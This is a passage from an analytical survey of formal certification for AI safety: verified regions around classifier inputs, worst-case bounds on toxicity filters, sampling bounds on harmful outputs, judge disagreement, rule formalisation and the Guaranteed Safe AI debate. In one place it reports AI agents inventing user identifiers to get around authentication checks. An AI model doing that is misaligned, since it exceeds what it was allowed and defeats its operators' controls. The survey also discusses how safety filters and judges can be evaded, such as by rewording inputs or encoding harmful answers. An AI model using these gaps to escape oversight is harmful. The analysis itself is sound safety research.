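Casadio and colleagues then trained the classifier on the boxes. Each training step searches a box for the point where the classifier does worst and adjusts the classifier to give the right answer there. This raised the share of boxes from word-level changes that Marabou could verify from 11.69% to 45.12%, while accuracy on ordinary test questions fell by about one percentage point. Adding the altered sentences to the training data as normal examples did not help, and Marabou verified 11.30% of the boxes in that case.

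The researchers attribute the gain to using regions based on meaning, but their results support this only in part. A classifier trained on plain cubes of similar volume reached 41.93% on the same boxes, so most of the gain seems to come from searching for worst-case points. The shape mattered more for boxes around reworded medical questions, where training on the boxes gave 82.24% and training on cubes gave 66.22%.

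These rates also depend on the verifier. On the network where Marabou verified 45.12% of the boxes, ERAN verified 10.75%. A failed proof from ERAN therefore often means that its bounds were too loose.

### The embedding gap

In this work, "embedding gap" refers to two problems. Almost none of the points in a region correspond to a sentence, just as the points between token embeddings don't correspond to tokens. The embedding model may also put sentences with different meanings in the same region.

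One example starts with the question "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot, reworded it as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The new sentence is no longer about whether the chatbot is a machine. If its embedding lies in a verified region, the proof guarantees that the classifier will still treat it as that question. This is the same error as in the invariance examples that Tramèr and colleagues found for images, but it is harder to notice in text. Anyone can look at a picture from a norm ball, but no procedure turns an arbitrary point in embedding space back into a sentence, so nobody can read through what a region contains.

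In an earlier preprint with the same main title, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) called a region falsifiable if a sentence with a different meaning falls inside it. The published version calls this an embedding error and measures it as the share of regions that contain at least one such sentence.

Bad paraphrases are one possible cause, because a box that encloses a faulty paraphrase includes the wrong meaning. Two people compared 290 altered sentences with the originals. One judged that 20% of Vicuna's rewordings of R-U-A-Robot questions no longer had the right label, and the other judged that 24% did not, but they often disagreed about which ones. Some rewordings of medical questions were also odd, such as "Baldness is upon thee!" for "Hair loss!"

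The researchers removed such sentences by discarding every variant whose embedding pointed in too different a direction from the original's. With the smallest embedding model, this removed a third of Vicuna's rewordings. However, the check relies on the embedding model to give similar meanings similar embeddings, which is one of the assumptions under test.

Casadio and colleagues then looked for embedding errors, using altered versions of sentences that do not ask about the chatbot's identity. The table shows the results after this filtering for their best classifier on each task.

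| Measure | R-U-A-Robot | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Regions verified | 21.89% of 3,400 | 73.47% of 989 |
| Variants inside verified regions | 21.65% of 44,013 | 70.6% of 15,530 |
| Verified regions with an embedding error | 3 | 0 |
| Sentences of the other class inside verified regions | 101 of 40,270 | 0 of 12,709 |

They report the three errors as 0.09% of all 3,400 regions. Only about 744 regions were verified, so the error rate among verified regions is about 0.4%. One of the sentences behind these errors was "You a chump", an altered version of "Are you a chump?" It resembles "Are you a robot?" with a word missing, the kind of sentence the researchers had used to build the boxes.

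The low rate is encouraging, but it is a lower bound, because the test sentences were not chosen to land inside the regions and someone searching for such sentences might find more. The right label for some of them is also unclear. Casadio and colleagues ask, for example, whether "what is your favorite food" should make a chatbot disclose that it is a machine.

The effect of an embedding error depends on which label the proof guarantees. If every point in the region gets the label "dangerous", a harmless sentence inside it causes a false alarm. If the label is "safe", a dangerous sentence inside it is certain to pass the filter. Casadio and colleagues therefore verify only regions for the questions the filter must catch.

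Low coverage is the more serious problem for the legal requirement. Nearly four fifths of the variants of known questions fall outside the verified regions. The classifier may still recognise them, but there is no proof that it will.

### The worst case in the last layer of a filter

In *Beyond Red-Teaming* (May 2026), Kezins, Ekka and colleagues used similar boxes to examine filters for toxic language. They trained three filters, based on the pretrained transformers BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They then ran 10,000 toxic texts through each filter and recorded the numbers in its last hidden layer, just before the final decision. They defined harm as the region around the resulting points.

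The final step of each filter, the classification head, multiplies these numbers by weights and sums the products and a constant, the bias. It then converts the total z into a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^-z). The filter flags the text if the score is above a threshold.

Because the sigmoid always rises with z, the lowest score in a box occurs where z is lowest. Since z is a weighted sum, this is always at a corner of the box. With limits lᵢ and uᵢ, weights wᵢ and bias b,

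z_min = Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

If σ(z_min) is above the threshold, the filter flags every point in the box. The calculation is exact and takes one pass through the coordinates. It also works for rotated boxes, because applying the same rotation to the weights leaves every score unchanged.

The earlier two-input formula, z = 2a - b - 0.5, can be treated as a head with weights (2, -1) and a bias of -0.5. Suppose the box is [0.4, 1.0] × [0.1, 0.6] and the score threshold is 0.5, which corresponds to z = 0. At the worst corner, (0.4, 0.6), z is 0.8 - 0.6 - 0.5 = -0.3. The score there is about 0.43, which is below the threshold, so the box fails.

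Cutting the second range to [0.1, 0.2] raises the minimum to 0.8 - 0.2 - 0.5 = 0.1. The lowest score is then about 0.52, and the box passes.

A box can fail even if the filter flags every text used to build it. Suppose the larger box encloses three texts at (0.4, 0.1), (0.7, 0.3) and (1.0, 0.6). Their totals are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, so the filter flags all three. The box fails at the corner (0.4, 0.6), which combines the worst first coordinate, from the first text, with the worst second coordinate, from the third. There may be no text that produces this point.

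### What the failed boxes add

Kezins and colleagues tried a single box around all the toxic texts, and also several smaller boxes around clusters of similar ones. Every configuration returned SAT for all three filters at both thresholds tested, meaning the region contains a point the filter does not flag. The results give one verdict per configuration, so they do not show how many of the smaller boxes failed.

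The researchers describe these results as proof of "safety holes", but the filters had already misclassified some of the texts used to build the boxes. The lowest scores among the 10,000 texts were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, far below every threshold. Any box that encloses such a text must fail, whatever else it contains.

Kezins and colleagues take the low scores as evidence that the failures reflect real errors and not just oversized boxes. This is correct, but it also means that the failed proof for the single box adds nothing to the error count. Running the filter on the 10,000 texts and counting the low scores would find the same errors and show how common they are. The smaller boxes might be more informative, since the clustering method can leave unusual texts out of every cluster. A clearer test would remove the misclassified texts, rebuild the boxes and verify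 them again, though a failure might still come from an empty corner of a box.

The boxes were also a poor match for toxic texts in general. In a separate test, the researchers built a box from 9,900 of the toxic texts and checked how many of the other 100 toxic texts, and how many of 100 benign texts, fell inside it. Llama's box contained only 23% of the held-out toxic texts. GPT-2's box contained 83%, but also a large share of the benign texts, so a successful proof for that box would have guaranteed false alarms on those benign texts.

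Kezins and colleagues partly attribute the Llama result to the larger model spreading its representations of harm widely. The number of dimensions may account for much of the result. A new text falls outside the box if any of its coordinates is a new maximum or minimum. With 9,900 earlier texts, the chance of this is 2/9,901 for each coordinate. If the coordinates were independent, a new text would fall inside the box about 86% of the time with 768 coordinates, as in the standard GPT-2, and about 44% of the time with Llama's 4,096. Fitting the rotation to the same 9,900 texts probably lowers the chance of falling inside further.

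### Gaussian coverage

The second method replaces the box with a probability distribution. Kezins and colleagues fit one or more Gaussians (multidimensional bell curves) to the 10,000 points. A weighted sum of Gaussian coordinates is also Gaussian, so they can calculate exactly what share of the fitted distribution lies above the threshold.

In the example with two inputs, suppose the points are centred on the middle of the larger box, (0.7, 0.35), and each coordinate varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. The total then has a mean of 1.4 - 0.35 - 0.5 = 0.55 and a standard deviation of √(4 × 0.01 + 0.01) ≈ 0.22. About 99.3% of the distribution lies above zero, even though the larger box fails.

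The next table shows this coverage beside each filter's results on a test set of 100 toxic and 100 benign texts. For GPT-2 and BERT, the lower threshold is the highest one at which the filter catches all 100 toxic texts. For Llama, the two thresholds are the same.

| Filter | Threshold | Toxic texts caught | Benign texts flagged | Gaussian coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85 | 25 | 90% |
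| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 100 | 83 | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100 | 3 | 80% |
| BERT | 0.48 | 86 | 6 | 55% |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100 | 59 | 100% |

With BERT, coverage is 100%, but the filter also flags 59 of the 100 benign texts. Neither coverage nor certified accuracy for harmful prompts means much without the false alarm rate.

The percentages also do not match how the filters perform on real texts. At 80% coverage, the Llama filter should have missed about 20 of the 100 toxic texts in the test, but it missed none. The BERT filter should have missed about 45 but missed 14. The calculation is exact for the fitted Gaussians, so the Gaussians evidently describe the texts badly. For Llama, the researchers had to use a simplified Gaussian that ignores correlations between coordinates, because fitting a full one requires far more texts than coordinates. Even a perfect fit would only give an average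 over typical toxic texts, while an attacker can choose an unusual one.

### Parts of the system outside the proof

The proofs of Kezins and colleagues start at the last hidden layer. They do not cover the transformer that turns a text into a point, so they cannot show that a new toxic text will land inside the region. If an attacker rewords a text until its point falls outside the region, the proof no longer applies to it. Casadio and colleagues' proofs also leave out the step that turns a sentence into the classifier's input.

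Someone could check whether a text lies in a verified region by running the transformer and comparing the text's coordinates with the region's limits, but running the classifier on the text would give its label directly. The proof is therefore useful mainly as a guarantee about texts that nobody has seen yet, and its value depends on how many of those texts will fall inside the region.

A failed proof is also difficult to act on. Kezins and colleagues cannot turn a failing point back into text, because the last hidden layer compresses the text into one list of numbers. A developer therefore learns that some point gets a low score, but doesn't learn which request to fix or whether any request produces that point. For images, a counterexample is a picture that the developer can look at and add to the training data.

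Harms that are absent from the sample get no region. Kezins and colleagues report that their toxic texts leave out several categories, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, privacy violations, and help with self-harm. To certify a filter for weapons requests this way, someone would first have to collect many such requests and decide which ones count as harmful. The certificate would then cover only the region around the collected requests, even if there are many other ways to ask.

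## Defining the harmful output with word lists, classifiers and judges

The certificates discussed so far have simple output conditions, such as "the label stays the same" or "the filter flags the prompt". For a model that writes text, the condition has to separate harmful answers from harmless ones. Nobody has a formal definition of harm, so the certificate relies on a judge, meaning whatever decides in practice whether an answer is harmful.

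### Four kinds of judge

| Judge | What it makes exact | What it leaves to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Word list or grammar | Which strings are forbidden | Whether those strings are the harmful ones |
| Trained classifier | The score of every string and the threshold | The labels on the training examples and the choice of threshold |
| Model with written rules | The wording of the rules | How each rule applies to a particular answer |
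| Human raters | The recorded verdicts | What counts as harm, and who decides when raters disagree |

Anyone can check whether an answer contains a forbidden word, but the word may be a poor sign of harm. A ban on a poison's name flags a refusal that mentions the poison but misses instructions that call it "the product".

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) combines written rules with trained classifiers. The rules, called a constitution, list permitted and forbidden kinds of content. They allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A language model writes example prompts and answers for each kind, and Anthropic trains classifiers on these examples. One classifier screens prompts, and another scores the answer as the model writes it, so the system can stop an answer midway. People can read and debate the constitution, but the system tests each answer by the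 classifier's score, which may differ from the rules wherever the examples did not convey what a rule meant. A follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), scores an answer together with the conversation that led to it, because some harmful answers look harmless on their own. This changes the template's condition from Q(f(x)) to Q(x, f(x)).

If a system withholds every answer that a classifier flags, then no answer that reaches the user is flagged, whatever the model writes. Proving this property adds no evidence of safety beyond the evidence that the classifier is accurate.

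### Answers that stay forbidden

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) present a formal framework that works with any of these judges. They require the set Λ of forbidden responses to be closed under continuation, meaning that if a response is in Λ, so is every longer response that begins with it. They take this idea from the verification of machines, where a robot that has hit an obstacle has violated its safety property regardless of what it does next. Since nobody can list every response in Λ, they define the set with a function that returns 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one. The function can be a word list, a classifier or a human moderator, because the method uses only the verdicts.

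Closure is reasonable for information that a reader can't unlearn. A warning at the end of an answer does not remove the working instructions above it. Closure is less suitable for claims, as this answer shows:

"Drinking bleach cures colds, according to some websites. They are wrong, and it can kill you."

The first four words of the answer would be dangerous advice on their own, but the full answer is a sound warning. A closed set cannot forbid the four-word answer and still allow the warning.

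*BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) also assumes closure and points out that some simple format rules violate it. For example, a rule requiring a complete date rejects "2024" but accepts "2024-10-15". *BEAVER* solves this by testing whether the text so far can still become a valid date. This would not help with the bleach example. A model can follow almost any opening with "That is false", so the test would rule out almost nothing until the answer ended.

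A better solution is to judge only finished answers. A model ends its answer with a special token that nothing can follow, so the finished four-word answer is not the beginning of the longer one. Waiting for the finished answer makes a search slower, because it can no longer discard every continuation of a bad opening at once.

Another option is temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies these operators to a numerical score of the text so far, such as a count of gendered words. A violation of an "always" condition is permanent, as closure requires. An "eventually" condition could require a refutation to appear, though the method would still need a way to recognise one. The paper's tool follows only the most likely tokens at each step, for example enough to cover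 90% of the probability. After ten tokens, the branches it kept might hold only 0.9^10, or about 35%, of the total probability, so a finding of "no harmful text" would leave up to 65% unchecked.

### Limits from samples

The simplest certificate comes from sampling. Nazeri and colleagues fix a prompt and let p be the probability that the model's answer to it is harmful. They draw n independent answers, count how many the judge flags, and calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval, a range that contains p with at least a chosen confidence 1 - α. This method doesn't need closure, because it judges only finished answers. If the judge flags none of them, the upper limit is

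1 - (α/2)^(1/n)

For 1,000 answers and 95% confidence, the two-sided limit is 1 - 0.025^0.001 = 0.0037, or 0.37%, using α/2 in the formula. A one-sided limit would be 0.30%, so a certificate should state which kind it uses.

The same calculation works if each of the 1,000 samples is a randomly drawn prompt with one answer to it. The limit then holds only for the distribution that produced the prompts, so it gives no information about prompts that the sampling procedure could never produce. Even within that distribution, the limit is compatible with one prompt in 300 getting a harmful answer every time, and someone who finds such a prompt can reuse it.

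In the experiments by Nazeri and colleagues, what counts as harmful depends heavily on the judge. One prompt asks for Python packages for hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi, and an answer counts as harmful if it names one of three tools. One answer warns that such hacking is illegal but counts as harmful because it then names Scapy, a general tool for working with network traffic. Another prompt asks for the ingredients of nitroglycerin, and the judge is a list of three acids. One flagged answer gives "glyceryl trinitrate" as an ingredient, which is another name for nitroglycerin.

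For the nitroglycerin prompt, sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens found no flagged answer and put p between 0 and about 5%. The paper's main contribution is a search that finds flagged answers and adds up their exact probabilities. In one setting, it raised the lower bound on p to about 6 in 10 million. This proves that the model can write a listed word, but not that it can give a usable recipe. A lower bound also can't show that a model is safe, only that it is unsafe by the judge's standard.

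### The properties BEAVER certifies

BEAVER bounds the probability that a model gives an acceptable answer to a single prompt. It uses the model's token probabilities instead of drawing samples, so the bounds have no sampling error. In a toy example, a model writes shell commands, and an answer is forbidden if it contains "rm" (which deletes files), "chmod" (which changes permissions) or the path of the password file. After eight runs of the model, the acceptable answers found so far have a total probability of 0.58 and the forbidden ones 0.09. The other 0.33 is unresolved, so the probability of an acceptable answer is between 0.58 and 0.91. However, this list would allow other commands that delete files in a real shell.

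In December 2025, Suresh and colleagues tested four open-weight models on three properties, running the model up to 100 times per case. They call a case risky if the model provably has a more than 10% probability of violating the condition.

| Task | An answer passes if | Cases | Result across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | It is a well-formed formula that equals the reference answer | 100 | Probability of passing between 34.3% and 35.6% for the lowest-scoring model, 43.5% and 45.4% for the highest |
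| Email privacy | It contains no address from a list of leaked ones | 100 | 66 to 69 risky cases |
| Secure code | It matches no pattern in a detector of insecure code | 204 | 50 to 86 risky cases |

With the same budget, sampling identified only 15 to 20 risky cases for email and 0 to 9 for code.

The mathematics condition comes closest to capturing meaning. A grammar checks the form of the answer, and a solver checks that its formula agrees with the correct one for all values of their variables. This is possible because a formula has an exact meaning and someone has supplied the correct answer, neither of which is true of a request for help with a weapon.

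The email condition shows how easily a formal definition can go wrong. The December paper defines it in two ways. Under the first, an answer passes if and only if it contains an address not on the list. Under the second, an answer fails if and only if it contains an address on the list. A refusal contains no address, so it fails under the first definition and passes under the second. A later version of the paper keeps only the second, with a list of 3,294 addresses. This still covers only part of what people mean by privacy, since an answer could reveal a phone number or spell out an address in words.

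For code, the early version claims closure because a matched pattern stays in the text. The later version states closure as an assumption about its rules. For example, a rule against using memory without checking that it was allocated could violate closure if the check came on the next line.

The later version adds toxicity and uses a classifier called Detoxify to judge it. An answer fails if any opening part of it scores at least 0.5. This definition guarantees closure, but an answer that quotes an insult to condemn it may fail because of the quotation. On 300 prompts designed to provoke toxic answers, Gemma-3-12B was risky on 281 and Qwen3-4B on 54. From these counts, the researchers calculate with 95% confidence that at least 90% of the prompt distribution is risky for Gemma and at least 14% for Qwen. Benchmarks rely on the same judges, as the researchers point out, but readers may trust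 a proof more than a benchmark score.

### Properties as programs in Lumos

BEAVER starts from a given prompt. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, present a programming language for describing where the prompts come from. A Lumos program draws a random prompt, sends it to the model, passes the answer to an external judge and records whether the answer passed. Lumos runs the program many times and calculates a limit, for example with the Clopper-Pearson method. One program, for a conversation with three turns, has the condition

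J(r₁) = 1 and J(r₂) = 1 and J(r₃) = 1

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the model's replies and J returns 1 for a safe reply. The judge sees each reply separately, so it would miss a dangerous procedure spread over all three. Lumos can also express relational properties. A program for social bias sends the model two prompts that differ only in a person's gender, and asks the judge whether the two answers are equivalent. It uses 1,000 samples.

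The statistics are valid only if the judge treats every sample independently and stays the same throughout the test. A judge that runs on a company's servers may not meet the second condition, because the company could update it partway through.

Chaudhary and colleagues also tested models that answer questions about driving scenes, with 200 samples per property. In one property, the road is always clear and the question is "Is a right turn possible?" An answer passes if it matches "yes", so a model that always said "yes" would get a perfect score. The model Qwen2-VL passed with a probability between 78% and 88% in clear weather, but only 3% to 10% in heavy rain. The researchers call this a critical safety risk. But in the failure they show, the model advises against turning because visibility is poor, which many people would call cautious.

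One test of email privacy combined Lumos with BEAVER. It used ten properties, each with 50 random prompts designed to extract an address. On average, the probability that Qwen3-4B kept the addresses private was between 52% and 76%, so the probability that it revealed one was at least 24%. Sampling one answer per prompt under the model's default settings instead gave a range of 94% to 99%. The researchers attribute the difference to the default settings, which make some of the answers that BEAVER counts less likely. A certificate therefore has to specify how the model chooses its tokens.

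Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the judge's accuracy but treat better judges as a separate research problem. This is reasonable for people designing a language, but someone relying on a certificate still needs to know how often the judge is wrong.

### How often judges disagree

Two judges can agree on a large share of answers by chance. If each flags a random 10% of answers, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of all answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model that judged counselling replies agreed with experts on 78% to 87% of replies, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

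Other comparisons with people gave better results. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the judge agreed with human raters on 86.7% of labels (kappa 0.71), almost as often as the raters agreed with each other (88.9%, kappa 0.76). Agreement also depends on the subject. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.71 between its judge and people for harmful instructions and 0.56 for ambiguous prompts.

Judges also disagree with each other. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared three safety classifiers on the same answers. Each flagged 14% to 20% of them, but the kappa agreement between pairs was only 0.47 to 0.66. ShieldGemma flagged far fewer answers about cyberattacks than the other two, and more about chemical weapons, radiological weapons and explosives. A model could therefore pass a test for weapons content with one of these judges and fail it with another.

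Judges disagreed more about requests that are not obviously harmful. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six language models to rate about 350 prompts. For prompts that sought advice in regulated fields such as finance, or asked the model to make decisions about people, the share rated safe ranged from 13% to 81% depending on the judge. For prompts about violence, crime and similar subjects, no judge rated more than 8% as safe. Translation also changed some verdicts. GPT-4o-mini's safety verdicts on answers to the prompts about violence, crime and similar subjects matched across six languages only about 85% of the time. Translation errors may explain some of these changes, but the others mean that the judge responded to something besides meaning.

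For a certificate, missed harm matters more than false alarms. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that its best judge agreed with people on 93% of 200 answers and that the judge's errors made models look safer than they were. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), the judge missed 26 harmful answers. The paper's other figures imply that people labelled about 195 answers as harmful, so the miss rate was about 13%. The paper reports 9.6% because it divides by all 270 answers, including the harmless ones. Its reported false alarm rate of 3.7% is also a share of all 270, and is about 13% when measured on the harmless answers alone.

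### How judge errors carry into a certificate

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give a formula that connects the judge's count to the true rate of harm. Let t be the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and f the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. Then

flagged rate = f + (t - f) × true rate

False alarms can only raise the flagged rate, so the true rate of harmful answers is at most the flagged rate divided by t, the share of harmful answers that the judge catches. Suppose a judge catches 80% of harmful answers and flags none of 1,000 answers, which limits the flagged rate to 0.37%. The true rate is then at most 0.37% / 0.8 = 0.46%. This limit, too, holds only for the prompt distribution that the tester sampled.

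The value of t is also estimated from a sample. If people labelled 20 answers as harmful and the judge caught 16, the estimate is 0.8, but a 95% interval extends down to 0.56. Using 0.56 raises the limit to 0.65%. Feng and colleagues include this uncertainty in their test, which combines a small set of human labels with a large set of judge labels.

False alarms make it harder to certify a safe model. Suppose the requirement is a harm rate below 1%. The judge that missed about 13% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged about 13% of harmless ones would flag 13.3% of the answers from a model that gave no harmful ones. For a model exactly at the limit, it would flag 0.1333 + 0.7333 × 0.01 = 0.1407, or about 14.1%. The tester has to tell these two rates apart, but the human check included only about 75 harmless answers, so the estimated false alarm rate has a standard error of almost 4 percentage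 points. More judge labels would not reduce this error, because it comes from the small number of human labels.

The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on the human-labelled answers and on the answers being certified. This assumption can fail if a developer trains the model to avoid flagged answers. The remaining harmful answers may then be mostly ones the judge misses, so the value of t measured before training would be too high. In an extreme case, a judge that can't decode a certain code would flag nothing if the model gave every harmful answer in that code.

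Finally, Feng and colleagues assume that each answer has one true label, but the raters in *EUDAIMONIA* disagreed on about one label in nine. Disagreement may be rarer on everyday answers, but a limit as low as 0.46% can still depend on which raters the tester chooses and how the tester settles their disagreements.

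## Translating rules and requirements into logic

The alternative to a learned judge is to write the rule in a formal language and let a program check whether an answer or action complies. The program's reasoning can be exact, but someone first has to translate the rule into logic. If the system being checked produces text, its answers need translating too.

### A refund rule and a weapons rule

Suppose an AI agent handles customer service under the rule "refunds over 100 dollars need a manager's approval". In logic, for every refund r,

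issued(r) ∧ amount(r) > 100 ⇒ approved(r)

The agent issues a refund by calling a software tool with the amount as a number, and a database records approvals. A program can therefore look up the value of every part of the formula and block a $150 refund that has no approval.

Even this rule leaves choices to the translator. The formula doesn't specify when the manager has to approve, so a stricter version would use temporal logic to require approval before the refund. The formula also allows two refunds of 60 dollars on the same order. Logic can instead express a limit on the total refunded per order, but it's unclear from the original sentence which limit the company meant.

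"Do not help anyone build a weapon" has an equally simple form. For every answer a, person p and object w,

weapon(w) ⇒ ¬helps_build(a, p, w)

The difficulty is that no database contains these predicates, which are the basic statements that a formula combines.

| Word | What a program would have to decide |
|---|---|
| help | Whether the person can do more with the answer than without it |
| anyone | Who will read the answer, including people the user forwards it to |
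| build | Whether explaining one step or naming a supplier counts |
| weapon | Whether a kitchen knife, a pesticide or a drone counts |

A list of banned chemical agents could replace "weapon" in part, but "help" would still have no definition.

One response is to keep the logic and use a language model to estimate how likely each predicate is to be true. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji and Wang, 2026) tested this on XSTest, a benchmark of unsafe prompts and harmless lookalikes. A model's rate of compliance with unsafe requests fell from 22.0% to 0.5%, compared with 6.0% for an ordinary language-model judge. People can inspect the rules and see which predicate triggered a refusal. However, judging whether each predicate holds still depends on a learned model, and another language model scored the results.

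### Well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning

Language models can also translate rules into logic. A formula is syntactically valid if it obeys the grammar of the formal language, and semantically correct if it has the same meaning as the original rule. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying and checking the behaviour of AI agents. Leading models wrote syntactically valid temporal logic more than 90% of the time, but no study reported a semantic error rate below 10% on open-ended tasks.

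The review's most specific figures come from Planetarium, a benchmark in which models translate task descriptions into PDDL, a planning language. GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases but described the right task in only 24.8%. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models probably do better. Dantas and colleagues give these figures their lowest certainty rating because they come from one benchmark. The 10% finding is also weaker than it seems, since it may partly reflect how few people have measured semantic errors on open-ended tasks.

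Recent results on narrower tasks are much better. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a system that generates several candidate formulas, finds where their meanings differ and uses the differences to guide the candidates towards one answer. It reached 96.4% and 100% accuracy on two strictly filtered benchmarks. The researchers had removed 48% of the benchmark data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies, so the scores apply mainly to sentences with one clear reading. When they tried to formalise law, the main obstacle was missing predicates, as with the weapons rule.

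Clearer wording helps even when a language model makes the final decision. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports that accuracy on a contract-review test rose from 76.1% with the original policy text to 84.4% with a more explicit version of each rule added.

Wrong translations are dangerous because they can pass a check. Suppose a model reverses the comparison in the refund rule, so that refunds under 100 dollars need approval. A test with an approved refund of 150 dollars passes under both versions. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) studied faulty formulas that get the same verdict as the correct formula. They found 260 among 950 model-written translations that ran without problems, and proved that no score based only on the verdict can tell such a formula from the correct one.

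The proposed remedy is a model trained to compare each formula with the original text. It ranked a correct translation above a faulty one about 96% of the time, compared with 86% for a vote among five attempts. "Correct" here means logically equivalent to a reference formula, so this evaluation cannot reveal a mistake in the reference. More varied test cases also help. For example, an unapproved refund of 150 dollars would expose the reversed comparison.

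### Checking answers and tool calls

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy. According to *VERAFI* (2025), it implements a method by Bayless and colleagues for turning natural language into SMT-LIB, a standard format for logic. A customer uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and the service extracts variables and rules from it. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives this example:

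(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)

In words, a full-time employee who has worked for more than 12 months is eligible for parental leave. The service then checks each answer in two steps:

1. Several language models translate the question and answer into values for the variables. If a full-time employee with 18 months of service asks about leave and the chatbot says yes, they produce isFullTime = true, tenureMonths = 18 and eligibleForParentalLeave = true.
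2. A solver, which is a program that determines whether logical statements can all be true together, compares these values with the rules. Here the answer follows from the rule, so the result is VALID.

AWS describes the second step as mathematically sound but acknowledges that the first, translation, can contain errors. It reports a confidence score, the share of models whose translations agree. Agreement is useful evidence that a translation is correct, but the models may all make the same mistake.

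The rule can also be incomplete. Suppose the employee has worked for only six months and the chatbot still says yes. The example rule does not make people with shorter service ineligible, so the solver should return SATISFIABLE rather than INVALID, meaning that the claim could be true or false. Most readers of the handbook would probably assume the missing half of the rule, but the policy has to include it.

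A VALID result covers only what the variables capture. In AWS's own example, the service might accept "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" if no variable records whether a note is fake. It would probably list the phrase as untranslated, but the customer has to act on that warning. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* says that the service reports problems without blocking answers and does not protect against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the input. In June 2026, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* announced a tool that revises a policy to make it pass the customer's tests, but the revised policy is only as reliable as those tests, as the reversed refund rule shows.

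The service suits questions such as parental leave because the company decides who is eligible. If the handbook is clear, a correct translation into logic leaves nothing out. No comparable document determines what counts as helping someone build a weapon.

Rules about an agent's actions avoid the second translation, because a tool call already has named fields. *LEANGUARD* (2026) presents a checker for tool calls that its developers proved correct with the proof assistant Lean. The guarantee depends on the written policy and on the accuracy of the information the checker receives. One experiment in the review by Dantas and colleagues illustrates the need for accurate information. A monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, mainly because they invented user identifiers to get around authentication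 checks. In the refund example, the program should therefore read the approval from the database instead of relying on the agent's report.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more ambitious use of formal methods, which covers the effects of an AI system's outputs on the world. It has three components:

- A world model predicts what would happen as a result of an output, and can include uncertainty.
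- A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable.
- A verifier checks whether the output meets the specification according to the world model, and may prove a limit on the probability of failure.

The specification for a system that controls a power grid might forbid any line from exceeding a certain temperature, and the verifier might prove that the chance of a violation in the next hour is below 1%. The template's output condition changes from Q(f(x)) to Q(W(f(x))), where W is the world model.

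The definition of harm belongs in the safety specification. An appendix suggests a definition based on a causal model, which describes how events bring about outcomes. An event causes harm if its outcome falls below a default level of utility and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome. Suppose an answer leaves its reader at 40 on a 100-point utility scale, while a refusal would have left the reader at 70. The answer causes harm if the default is 70, but not if it is 30.

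The definition is exact, but someone has to supply the scale and the default. For weapons uplift, the default would be what a person could do without the model. The world model would also have to predict what readers do with an answer.

### What the critics and the reply establish

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the proposal has "just moved [the original problem] around a bit". A developer still has to show that the world model matches reality, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort studying specific threats directly. Andrew Dickson makes a similar argument in an essay quoted in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. He points out that engineers verified the software of the Perseverance Mars lander against internal faults but proved nothing about the physical landing. He also does not expect proofs that a chatbot will never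 misinform anyone.

According to the published reply, guarantees do concern a model of the world, but the model need not be exact. It can be a sound overapproximation, which includes everything that could happen and possibly more. A model that predicts only that the temperature will be below 50 degrees is correct whether the true value is 20 or 45. A monitor can also compare predictions with observations and switch to a backup controller if they diverge.

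The reply is to apply the same idea to the specification. For example, a DNA synthesiser could refuse any viral sequence whose proteins might let a virus enter human cells. This would also block some useful gene therapies, but it replaces "harmful to humans" with a narrower question that biologists might be able to answer. A sequence that codes for a toxin would need a separate test.

The critics establish that every such guarantee is conditional on the world model and the specification. Moving the problem may still be worthwhile, because the new version may be easier to check, as with the refund rule. The reply shows that a model can be imprecise and still useful, but whether an overapproximation includes everything that could happen is still an empirical question. A backup controller also helps only if the system can recover, so it can't help once someone has read dangerous instructions.

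The two sides are closer on language models than they first appear. The reply concedes that the approach is not promising for safe chatbots, because natural language is so open that specifying safety formally "seems intractable". It describes power grids and supply chains as much better candidates.

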